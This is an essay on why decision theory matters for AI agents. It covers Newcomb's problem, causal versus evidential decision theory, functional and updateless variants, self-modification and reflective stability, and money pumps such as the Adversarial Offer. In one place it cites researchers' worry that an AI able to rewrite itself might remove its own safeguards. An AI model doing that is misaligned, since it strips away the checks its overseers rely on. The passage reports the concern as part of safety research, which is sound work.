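# Why decision theory matters for AI agents: exploitability, reflective stability and cooperation

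## Newcomb's problem and AI agents that can be predicted

A decision theory is a rule that ranks the acts open to an agent, given what the agent believes and wants. Philosophers have debated the right rule for decades, mostly with human choosers in mind. Some AI safety researchers claim that the question also matters for advanced AI, because a system's decision theory would affect its safety and its dealings with others. They ask whether the agent is exploitable, meaning that another party can profit from offers that the agent knowingly accepts at a loss, when it could decline and lose nothing. They also ask whether the agent is reflectively stable, meaning that it would keep its decision procedure if it could replace it, and whether it would cooperate with agents that reason as it does, including its own copies. These arguments start from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone predicts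 an agent's choice before the agent makes it.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that decision theory matters for safety because a system much more capable than people could cause a catastrophe with one poor decision at a critical moment. Its builders therefore need a highly reliable decision procedure, and good test results do not establish that reliability. Their example is an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate designs, to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced an oscillator on a simulated circuit board, but on the real board it turned the tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that builders have to understand why an algorithm would choose well in unforeseen situations, which requires a precise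 definition of the best available action.

It is easy to accept that high stakes call for reliable AI systems, but less clear that reliability depends on decision theory. Developers train today's language models rather than programming a decision rule into them, and no computer could run the ideal procedure that Soares and Fallenstein want to define. Soares and Fallenstein therefore need a further premise, which they accept, that a practical system will approximate some decision rule and that an approximation of a faulty rule will also be faulty. Newcomb's problem is the usual test for such faults.

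### One box or two

The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone, or both. Earlier, an accurate predictor examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Nothing the agent does now will change the contents.

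| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the predictor has predicted, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. Yet most agents who take both leave with $1,000, while most who take only the opaque box leave with $1,000,000.

The two established decision theories disagree here. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause, and does not treat the act as evidence about facts it cannot affect. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good an outcome the agent should expect, given that it does the act. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, locate the disagreement in a hidden state, a fact that the agent cannot see when it chooses. In Newcomb's problem the hidden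 state s is whether the opaque box is full. Write u(s, a) for the payoff of act a in state s. Where the state and the act together fix the outcome, the formulas reduce to:

EDT: value of a = Σₛ P(s | a) × u(s, a)

CDT: value of a = Σₛ P(s) × u(s, a)

EDT and CDT use the same payoffs but weight them differently. EDT weights each state by its probability given the act, while CDT uses the state's probability without regard to the act. CDT does this because it models a choice as an intervention from outside, which removes the link between the act and its causes, so the act gives no evidence about what is in the box.

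Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time about agents of either kind, and that the agent starts with a probability of one half that the box is full. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a full box given that the agent takes one box is (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99. Given that it takes both, the probability is 0.01. The values under EDT are then:

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
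- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Under CDT the probability of a full box stays at one half whichever act the agent considers:

- one box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000
- both boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

A different starting probability would raise or lower both CDT values together, and they would remain $1,000 apart.

EDT and CDT conflict whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) shows that EDT favours one box when R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, where R is the accuracy. This simplifies to R > 0.5005. CDT takes both boxes at every accuracy. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at 60% accuracy, but Neal thinks many people would take only one.

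One-boxers challenge two-boxers to explain why one-boxers end up richer if taking both boxes is rational. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would want you to take both, whatever it contained. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational people, and their wealth is no reason to copy them. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) respond in *Functional Decision Theory* that the predictor rewards the predicted act, however the agent arrives at it, so any agent who predictably takes one box gets the million. That seems right as a description of the set-up, but a two-boxer can accept it and still think the predictor rewards the wrong act.

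Neal describes a variant that further weakens the argument from wealth. The predictor estimates what most people in some population would do. It fills the opaque box for everybody if the majority would take one box, and for nobody otherwise. A participant who considers herself typical should still treat her own choice as evidence about the majority, so EDT still favours one box. But within any given population, people who take both boxes always leave $1,000 richer than people who take one, so the argument from wealth depends on the predictor making a separate prediction for each person.

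### The case against EDT

EDT has a problem of its own. In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes its hosts like petting cats and also makes them ill. An agent must choose whether to pet a kitten. Everitt and colleagues suppose that half of all agents have the parasite, and that 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones pet the kitten. Petting is worth 1 and the illness −10. The probability that the agent is infected is 0.8 if it pets the kitten and 0.2 if it refrains. EDT therefore values petting at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not petting at 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so it refrains. CDT leaves the probability of infection at 0.5 for either choice and values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, so it pets the kitten.

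So the EDT agent gives the kitten back. If the agent has the parasite, returning the kitten doesn't cure it, and the agent has missed out on the kitten as well. The philosopher David Lewis called this sort of behavior "managing the news". In the older version of the problem, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, in an imaginary world where smoking itself is harmless. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) observes that statisticians would call this pattern confounding, because a common cause produces a correlation between act and outcome even where the act has no effect. Nearly everyone who has written on the smoking version agrees that the agent should smoke, so it is a much less contested counterexample to EDT than Newcomb's problem.

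Defenders of EDT answer that a realistic agent already knows its own inclinations. If the parasite works by producing an urge to pet cats, the agent can notice the urge before it acts. The urge is evidence of infection, but once the agent has taken it into account, petting the kitten is no further evidence, so EDT recommends petting. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, and Ellery Eells developed its best-known form.

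However, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same reasoning makes an EDT agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since an agent that is already sure of its own leaning learns nothing about the box by acting on that leaning. The defence therefore corrects EDT's choice in the kitten case but gives up one-boxing, the result that made EDT attractive.

It also covers only causes that work through beliefs and desires the agent can notice. Neal imagines a lesion that leaves everyone's desire to smoke the same but changes which decision rule a person uses. The person then has no urge to detect, and the choice itself is evidence of whether they have the lesion. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, thinks it absurd that a lesion could work this way in people. Such a cause is easier to picture in software, because a programmer could change a program's decision rule without changing its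 goals.

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether its followers get the most utility. By that standard, an agent should take one box and pet the kitten. No agent following plain CDT or plain EDT does both.

### Why the issue is sharper for software

Much AI research models an agent as separate from its environment. The agent acts and observes, and the environment holds no other information about it. This is accurate for a chess program but wrong for an embedded agent (Everitt and colleagues say "physicalistic"), which is part of the world it acts in, so other things in that world can carry information about its choices. A problem with Newcomb's structure requires little more than that, just a state that the act does not affect but whose probability differs once one knows the act. People create such states whenever they predict one another. Employers guess which employees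 they can trust, and parents guess what their children are up to, and their guesses are often substantially better than chance.

Software is far easier to predict than a person, because anyone who has an AI's source code can study it and run it. Neal notes that digital computers let an operator duplicate a program's state exactly. In Neal's example, the program deliberates in an artificial environment with no video feed or other outside input, so a predictor could run the duplicate on a faster machine and know the choice before the original makes it. Human brains cannot currently be copied this way, and quantum physics may make perfect copies impossible. An AI that reads the live internet is harder to predict than the program in Neal's example, because the predictor would have to give the copy the same inputs.

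A predictor only slightly better than chance is enough for EDT to favour giving up the sure gain if the gain that depends on the prediction is much larger. Let k be the sure gain (the $1,000), M the gain that depends on the prediction (the $1,000,000), and R the predictor's accuracy. EDT favours giving up the sure gain when R > 1/2 + k/(2M). This threshold is 50.05% when M is a thousand times k and 55% when M is ten times k. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI whose programmers understand it well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. At that accuracy, CDT and EDT disagree in a choice with Newcomb's structure whenever k is less than 80% of M.

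CDT can also recommend taking one box if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy, and gives each an even chance. If it is the copy, deciding on one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it is the original, the same decision costs $1,000. Counting only what the decision causes, taking one box therefore gains an average of (1,000,000 − 1,000) / 2 = $499,500. Neal recommends one box in this case, but two boxes against a predictor that relies on statistics about groups of people. The argument assumes that the copy cares what the original receives, and that the predictor's computer contains something the agent could mistake itself for. It therefore does not apply to a predictor that reasons about the agent's source code without running it. Neal leaves open whether the correct choice for an AI is the same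 as for a human.

There is some evidence that a decision theory can enter an AI system through engineering choices, even though philosophers haven't agreed on which theory is correct. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theoretical framework for learning among several agents, adopts a form of EDT in which the agent updates on each action as it considers it. It does so partly because this allows cooperation that CDT rules out, and partly because current predictive models in machine learning estimate the conditional probabilities that EDT uses and do not easily allow the interventions that CDT requires. This convenience does not make EDT correct, but it partly answers the worry that nobody builds AI systems around these theories.

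### Timeless and functional decision theory

Two newer decision theories are meant to take one box in Newcomb's problem and still pet the kitten. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010, arguing in part from what a CDT agent would bind itself to do in advance, and Yudkowsky and Soares later developed functional decision theory (FDT). Under both, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an act and an accurate prediction of it agree for the same kind of reason that two working calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. When an FDT agent considers taking both boxes, it therefore supposes that the prediction would have been different too, and at 99% accuracy it compares an expected 990,000 for one box with 11,000 for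 both. A lesion or a parasite contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so the agent treats its presence as fixed, and smokes or pets the kitten. But a decision procedure, considered as a mathematical function, has only one output for a given input, so an agent that works out what would follow from a different output is doing something like working out what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

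### A divided field

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. *Survey Results*, from the latest PhilPapers survey in 2020, shows that of the 1,071 philosophers who answered, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and another 31% gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Decision theorists favoured two boxes more strongly, by 73% to 21% among the 48 who answered.

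Sjölander blames part of the deadlock on authors who declare that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. The complaint fits the dispute over wealth, in which one-boxers compare the average winnings of agents who choose differently, while two-boxers ask what a particular agent could still gain once the contents of the boxes are fixed. The two-boxers' question is at least a natural one for a person in front of the boxes, but the designer of an AI may be choosing its decision rule before any predictor has examined it.

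## Agents that can rewrite or bind themselves

An AI that can edit its own code before the predictor examines it is in much the same position as that designer. Yudkowsky (2010) concluded in *Timeless Decision Theory* that a CDT agent with this ability would stop following CDT.

Suppose the predictor examines the agent at 7am and the agent chooses at 8am. At 6am the agent can leave its code alone, or add an exception that makes it take one box in Newcomb's problem. Because the predictor will examine the edited code, adding the exception causes it to fill the opaque box, an ordinary causal effect that CDT counts. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent expects $990,000 with the exception and $11,000 without it, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the edit. If the agent can edit its code only at 8am, it sees nothing to gain from doing so and takes both boxes.

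CDT is not reflectively stable, because an agent that follows it and expects to face Newcomb's problem would prefer to follow a different decision theory. Yudkowsky applies the same test to agents that can't edit themselves. A two-boxer fails it if she hears about the experiment a week early and wishes she were a one-boxer.

Causal theorists can reply that the agent has not contradicted itself. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he expects the Sirens to change what he wants. The CDT agent's wants never change, and it prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at both 6am and 8am. It binds itself in order to influence the predictor, as a player in a game might commit to a move to influence an opponent. It decides differently at the two times because only the early decision can have that influence.

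### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky answers that a follower of EDT could make the same kind of excuse. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Soda, an experimenter assigns each participant one of two sodas at random. The first produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the second for vanilla. The participant then picks an ice cream. Anyone who eats vanilla gets $1,000, and everyone who drank the first soda later receives $1,000,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who picked each flavour had drunk the soda that produces a desire for it. The desire is unconscious, so the participant can't detect it and the tickle defence doesn't apply.

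At the moment of choice, EDT treats the flavour as evidence about the soda:

- chocolate: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000
- vanilla: 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

Before anyone has drunk anything, a binding choice of flavour is no evidence about which soda the experimenter will assign, so the chance of the million is one half either way:

- chocolate: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000
- vanilla: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 501,000

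The EDT agent would therefore bind itself to vanilla in advance, and eat chocolate if it had not.

| | Would bind itself to | Chooses in the moment |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes |
| EDT, Newcomb's problem | one box | one box |
| CDT, Newcomb's Soda | vanilla | vanilla |
| EDT, Newcomb's Soda | vanilla | chocolate |

An evidential theorist could say that the two decisions differ because they carry different news. Yudkowsky expects causal theorists to reject this, since somebody who eats vanilla gets the same payoff no matter when she made up her mind. But the same is true of somebody who takes one box, so he thinks causal theorists should give up their own excuse too. I doubt that a committed causal theorist would find this persuasive, because CDT is the view that a decision's effects matter and the news it carries does not.

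Yudkowsky also tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four chose vanilla, though one first answered chocolate. Four people are too few to generalize from, but the combination of one box and vanilla is interesting because neither theory recommends it in the moment, yet an agent following either theory would bind itself to it beforehand.

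### Which problems are a fair test

An agent can have reason to change its decision procedure even when nothing is wrong with it. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that offers a parent box A, with $1,000, or box B, with $2,000, and will kill her daughter unless she picks by alphabetical order. It reads her thoughts, so choosing box A to save her daughter doesn't count. A parent who could edit her own code would make herself choose alphabetically for this one decision, but that wouldn't show that alphabetical order is a good way to decide. An agent could benefit from becoming almost any kind of agent if somebody powerful enough rewarded the change.

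He therefore has to limit himself to problems where payoffs can depend on what the agent decides, or would decide, but not on how or when it decides. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. Nozick's original version does not quite qualify, because his predictor also leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to decide by flipping a coin.

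A causal theorist can propose a stricter standard of fairness, on which payoffs may depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky accepts that no agent beats CDT on such problems, and that a CDT agent facing only these problems would keep using CDT. The remaining dispute is whether a fair problem can include other people's predictions.

Yudkowsky's best case against causal decision theory (CDT) is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert. Rescuing him would cost the driver $20, and the driver will do it only if he expects the man to pay him $100 in town. Once in town, a selfish CDT agent has no reason to pay. If the driver can tell this from the man's face, he will leave him in the desert. The driver wants only his $100, not to reward irrationality. A CDT agent can pay to protect its reputation, but that helps only with drivers who go by past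 behaviour. Yudkowsky argues that CDT miscalculates whenever an agent's face reveals anything about its future choice, even if the dependence is only 0.0001. That seems right on his assumptions, although such a small error would seldom change what the agent does.

The philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, accepts that a two-boxer may envy a one-boxer. His character Rachel takes the $1,000 and admits she would have been better off as the type who refuses it, like her friend Irene. Joyce says Rachel envies Irene's options and can still think Irene chose badly. Yudkowsky objects that Irene got those options only by being someone who would take one box. I don't think either of them is mistaken, because Joyce is judging a choice at 8am and Yudkowsky is judging a rule at 6am.

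Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that cares only about outcomes and expects to face such problems would want a decision procedure other than CDT. An agent that cared enough about following CDT for its own sake would keep it, and he does not claim to have shown that CDT is irrational.

### What a CDT agent would turn into

The designers of a self-editing AI still need to consider which decision theory it starts with, because a CDT agent would only partly repair its own. Yudkowsky described the result in an earlier article, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. A CDT agent that edits itself at 7am would adopt something like timeless decision theory for cases where its code has physical effects after 7am. It would keep CDT for anything that depends on its code as it stood before 7am. The new agent therefore takes one box if the predictor examines it after 7am, but both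 boxes if the predictor examined it before then. It is also stable, because by its own reasoning it gains nothing from a further edit that cannot affect the earlier prediction.

Soares and Fallenstein show how somebody could exploit this. A researcher obtains an AI's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After he has the code, but before he decides, the AI gets a chance to edit itself so that it would refuse. The researcher knows this and predicts from the original code whether it will.

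An AI that would make the edit is safe, because the researcher foresees that it would refuse to pay and doesn't release the virus. A CDT agent doesn't make the edit. It reasons that the researcher is studying its old code, which it can no longer affect. If the virus will be released anyway, losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the agent wants to remain able to pay. If it were certain that the researcher would predict payment, it would even give up $49 million to avoid the edit. Earlier warning would not help, because a CDT agent treats a prediction made from its original code as beyond its control from the moment it starts running.

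In an older defence of standard decision theory, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. The principle would excuse CDT's poor showing in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent with enough warning would bind itself and collect the million. It would not excuse CDT in the virus case, because the agent can bind itself there and chooses not to.

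### Stability as a requirement of rationality

Some researchers now treat stability as a requirement of rationality. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) hold that a decision theory which recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent, and they count CDT's behaviour in Newcomb's problem as a failure. They worry that an AI that wants to change itself might remove its own safeguards, so they look for conditions under which an agent would choose not to modify itself.

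Under updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it made its observations. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. A UDT agent therefore hands over the $10 even when it can see that the coin came up heads, whereas CDT and EDT agents refuse.

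Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns a version of UDT that selects a whole policy at once. Every policy that includes editing itself has a counterpart that behaves the same way without the edit. If payoffs depend only on behaviour, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to edit itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one computation has no later decisions to trust, whereas realistic agents have to work things out as they go.

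Another version of UDT chooses one act at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. Two green presses earn $10, two red presses earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent thinks the chance of green on the other occasion is below one third, it presses red. Demski and colleagues prove this version stable only by assuming that such problems don't arise and that some other strong conditions hold. One is that the agent can judge the value of its future choice as well as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The theorems therefore apply to idealised agents and give little reason yet to expect stability from a system anybody could build.

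Stability alone is also easy to achieve. Yudkowsky notes in a footnote that an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option would keep this rule when choosing among decision theories, since none comes before "alphabetical".

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects the idea that a good rule to have is always a good rule to follow. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay him $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Schwarz calls this insane advice for somebody who is already being blackmailed. Agents in that position do much better if they follow CDT. FDT agents may still do better over a lifetime, and Schwarz agrees that an engineer would care about that comparison, but the result depends on the agent's environment. If someone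 is out to punish FDT agents, the engineer shouldn't build one. Yudkowsky's fairness assumption excludes such people from the test, although a real agent could still meet them.

Schwarz gives another case, this time without any punishment. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. Under FDT he should have children, because if FDT recommended against it, his father would probably not have had him. A defender of FDT can answer that a rule against having children would have left no son to benefit from it. Schwarz objects that the man already exists, and that following FDT will give him a worse life than a CDT agent would have in his place.

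Schwarz suggests that engineers keep CDT and change what the agent wants. An agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will stay away. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. I find that claim more convincing for people than for software, since others can copy a program and run it to predict its choice. Designers might also hesitate to make a powerful system prefer mutual ruin to paying.

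### Decisions in several steps

So far the arguments have compared a choice with an earlier commitment, mostly in words. Everitt and colleagues put both into one calculation. Their agent acts, observes something, and acts again until a fixed final step. It may only adopt a policy that it will still want to follow at each later step, so it can't simply assume that it will resist temptation. Write h for the history so far, a for the next act and e for what the agent observes next. Each theory then values an act by

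value of a after h = Σₑ P(e | …) × (u(e) + value of continuing after h, a, e)

and the theories differ in what fills the gap:

- act-based EDT uses P(e | h, a), so the next act is evidence about the hidden state
- policy-based EDT uses P(e | h, a, the rest of the policy), so what the agent would do later is evidence too
- CDT uses P(e | h, do(a)), where "do" means setting the act from outside

Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT does not split into two versions. CDT treats the later acts as set from outside, which cuts their link to the hidden state, so they carry no information about it. They also come too late to affect the next observation. Adding them to the formula therefore leaves the probability of that observation unchanged.

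In one of their examples, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Signing ensures that the predictor expects one box. With a 99% accurate predictor, and an even starting chance that the box is full, the values are:

| Policy | EDT, either version | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
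| Refuse, take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The CDT agent pays $300,000 to sign the contract because it expects to end up with $700,000 if it signs and $501,000 if it refuses. It then takes one box, since the fine for taking both is larger than the $1,000 in the transparent box. EDT agents of both versions refuse the contract because they will take one box anyway, and they expect $990,000. The CDT agent's estimate of $501,000 for refusing is too high. Agents that refuse and take both boxes would average $11,000 against this predictor, but CDT does not treat the agent's own future choice as evidence that the opaque box is empty.

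EDT does worse when the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. Once an EDT agent has seen the contents, it takes both boxes, because its choice gives it no further evidence about what is inside. Looking is worth $501,000 under act-based EDT and $11,000 under policy-based EDT, while taking one box unseen is worth $990,000, so both kinds of agent refuse free information. A CDT agent takes both boxes either way and is indifferent to looking. If someone shows an EDT agent the contents unasked, it also takes both boxes. Yudkowsky points out that any agent able to edit itself before the prediction would make itself leave the $1,000 behind, even when it can see the million. EDT is therefore unstable in a version of Newcomb's problem too.

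The two versions of EDT lead to different choices in a longer version of the cat parasite story. The rates of infection and petting are the same as before, and the illness still lowers utility by 10, but now a doctor can cure the infection with a treatment that lowers utility by 4. An untreated agent meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if it is infected and with probability 1 if it is healthy. An agent following either version of EDT would not pet the kitten, so it must choose between seeing the doctor, which has a utility of −4, and skipping the doctor and not petting.

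Under act-based EDT, staying away from the doctor is not evidence of infection. The probability of being infected and meeting no kitten is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With the remaining probability of 0.6, the agent meets a kitten and doesn't pet it, which lowers the probability of infection to 1/21. Staying away has an expected value of 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3, so the agent sees the doctor.

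Policy-based EDT also counts the plan not to pet as evidence of health, before any kitten has appeared. This lowers the chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten from 0.4 to 10/31 (the paper's appendix once misprints it as 20/31). Skipping the doctor then has an expected utility of 10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21), or about −3.5. The agent therefore skips the doctor because of how it would behave towards a hypothetical kitten.

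But the −3.5 depends on the model requiring a meaningless second move from an agent that meets no kitten. That move matches the policy only half the time, which makes the policy look less typical of infected agents, who usually meet no kitten. Without the meaningless move, staying away is worth about −5.1, and policy-based EDT sees the doctor instead. The example works better if the agent treats its disposition towards kittens as the evidence, whether or not it meets one. The probability of infection is then 0.2, and staying away is worth −2.

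Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither CDT nor EDT is the final answer. They add that their own framework is incomplete, because its causal graphs cannot represent the connection between an agent and an opposing program with the same source code. The other program defects exactly when the agent does, but neither choice causes the other.

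## A buyer who loses money to a seller who predicts him

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem wins less than a one-boxer but loses nothing he already had. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale in which a CDT agent pays for something it could have declined for free. As soon as it has paid, the agent expects to lose money on the purchase.

### The Adversarial Offer

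In the Adversarial Offer, two boxes cost $1 each, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy neither, both boxes hold $3. The buyer and seller agree that her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of holding $3. His expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so an EDT agent buys nothing.

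A CDT agent uses the probabilities he had before treating his own choice as evidence. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities he gives to the seller having predicted box 1 and box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. A box holds money unless she predicted that he would take it, so

- P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂
- P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums total 1 + p₀ and can't both be below one half. The CDT agent therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying at least one of the boxes, so he buys one. Once he has paid, he treats the purchase as evidence, as he would any other past event, and agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

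The seller can do this with any accuracy above one half. Let R be her accuracy and x the prize in dollars. A CDT agent expects to gain at least x/2 − 1 dollars from buying at least one of the boxes, which is positive if x is above 2. The buyer loses money on average if (1 − R) × x is less than 1. Any prize between $2 and $1/(1 − R) meets both conditions. At 60% accuracy, the upper limit is $2.50. With a prize of $2.20, the CDT agent expects to gain at least $0.10 but loses an average of 1 − 0.4 × 2.20 = $0.12.

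People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) applies a similar money pump to advanced AI. A CDT agent repeatedly plays a game against a predictor that has its source code, and loses every round. Experience wouldn't help an agent facing the Adversarial Offer either. It could learn that the seller is almost never wrong, but whatever probabilities it assigned to her next prediction, it would still expect to gain at least $0.50 by buying one of the boxes.

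### Why a seller would bother

A two-boxer won't overpay to take part in Newcomb's problem, because he expects the opaque box to be empty. Joyce excuses him on the grounds that he had only poor options. That excuse is weaker in the Adversarial Offer, where the buyer could have kept his dollar. A causal theorist can still correctly point out that the EDT agent turns down two boxes that probably hold $3 each, since the seller probably expected him to buy nothing, but the agent keeps all his money.

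The Adversarial Offer also helps answer the objection that Newcomb-like problems are too rare to matter. Ahmed considers Newcomb's problem science fiction. Neal thinks a moderately accurate version is feasible with present technology, using statistics about groups of people, but he doesn't expect anybody to set one up, for practical, ethical and financial reasons. If he is right, two-boxers lose almost nothing in practice. But the seller in the Adversarial Offer makes a profit, so she has a reason to look for CDT agents. If she had a copy of a trading program, she could study it privately and then make the offer to everyone who used it.

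### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier decision that turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer she will cancel the sale if he pays her $0.20. On Monday he can't commit to what he will choose on Tuesday, but he could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

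A CDT agent knows on Monday that he would buy a box on Tuesday. He evaluates that purchase as he would a stranger's and expects it to lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20 to avoid it. He would do the same if he followed EDT on Monday and knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday. This is a Dutch book, a set of offers that he finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. A guaranteed loss makes the argument cleaner because it no longer depends on how to calculate an expected loss, which CDT and EDT disagree about.

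On Monday, the buyer disagrees with what he will do on Tuesday. He can't excuse this as CDT agents can in Newcomb's problem, by saying that what he can cause changes in between, because the seller has already made her prediction by Monday.

Demski had made a related argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a forum post that he later replaced with a better version. His example is Death in Damascus, in which a man can stay in the city or flee, and Death waits wherever it predicts he will be. A CDT agent that is equally likely to do either thinks it has a 50% chance of surviving. While the agent is choosing, Demski offers it a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if it survives, which it values at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Right after the choice, he offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay him 3 if it survives. The agent now expects to die, so it accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so the agent loses 0.5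 whether or not it survives. One commenter objected that a CDT agent might never finish deliberating, because each tentative choice would give it a reason to reconsider.

The certain loss in the opt-out version depends on how CDT treats decisions spread over time. The following calculation is my own. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer uses his forecast of Tuesday's purchase as evidence about the boxes. In the sequential CDT of Everitt and colleagues, an agent's past acts are evidence about the hidden state, but its present and future acts are not. The hidden state here is the seller's prediction. Refusing to pay on Monday is then worth

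- with the forecast as evidence: 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25
- without it: 3 × (the larger of the two probabilities of money) − 1, which is at least $0.50

Paying is worth −$0.20, so Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer pays, while a follower of sequential CDT refuses. He refuses even if doing so tells him something about the prediction, because the larger probability is at least one half whatever he believes. He avoids the Dutch book only because he is too optimistic about Tuesday, when he buys a box and loses $0.25 on average. Paying would have cost him $0.05 less.

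This result also requires the box to open as soon as he pays. If he had to make another decision before it opened, even a trivial one, the purchase would already be in the past when he saw the contents. Sequential CDT would then value buying a box at −$0.25, and he would buy nothing. Such a delay seems like something that shouldn't matter to a rational buyer.

### Can the buyer be unpredictable?

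A seller with the source code of a deterministic program can predict the program perfectly. A defender of CDT who claimed that nobody can predict a CDT agent well enough to exploit it would therefore have to conclude that no deterministic program can follow CDT. The Adversarial Offer would then not count against CDT, but CDT would be irrelevant to many of the AI systems for which people want a decision theory.

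Letting the buyer toss a coin is more promising. If he chooses between the boxes by tossing a fair coin that the seller can't predict, his box holds $3 at least half the time, and he gains at least $0.50 on average. But CDT never ranks tossing a coin above taking the box that looks better. It permits a toss only when the boxes look equally good, and the seller could break the tie by adding a cent to one of them.

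The seller could also watch the buyer and empty both boxes if he tosses a coin. Tossing would then cause him to lose about $1, so a CDT agent would choose without the coin, and she could exploit him as before. If she instead left both boxes empty whenever she predicted a toss, he might suspect this and buy nothing.

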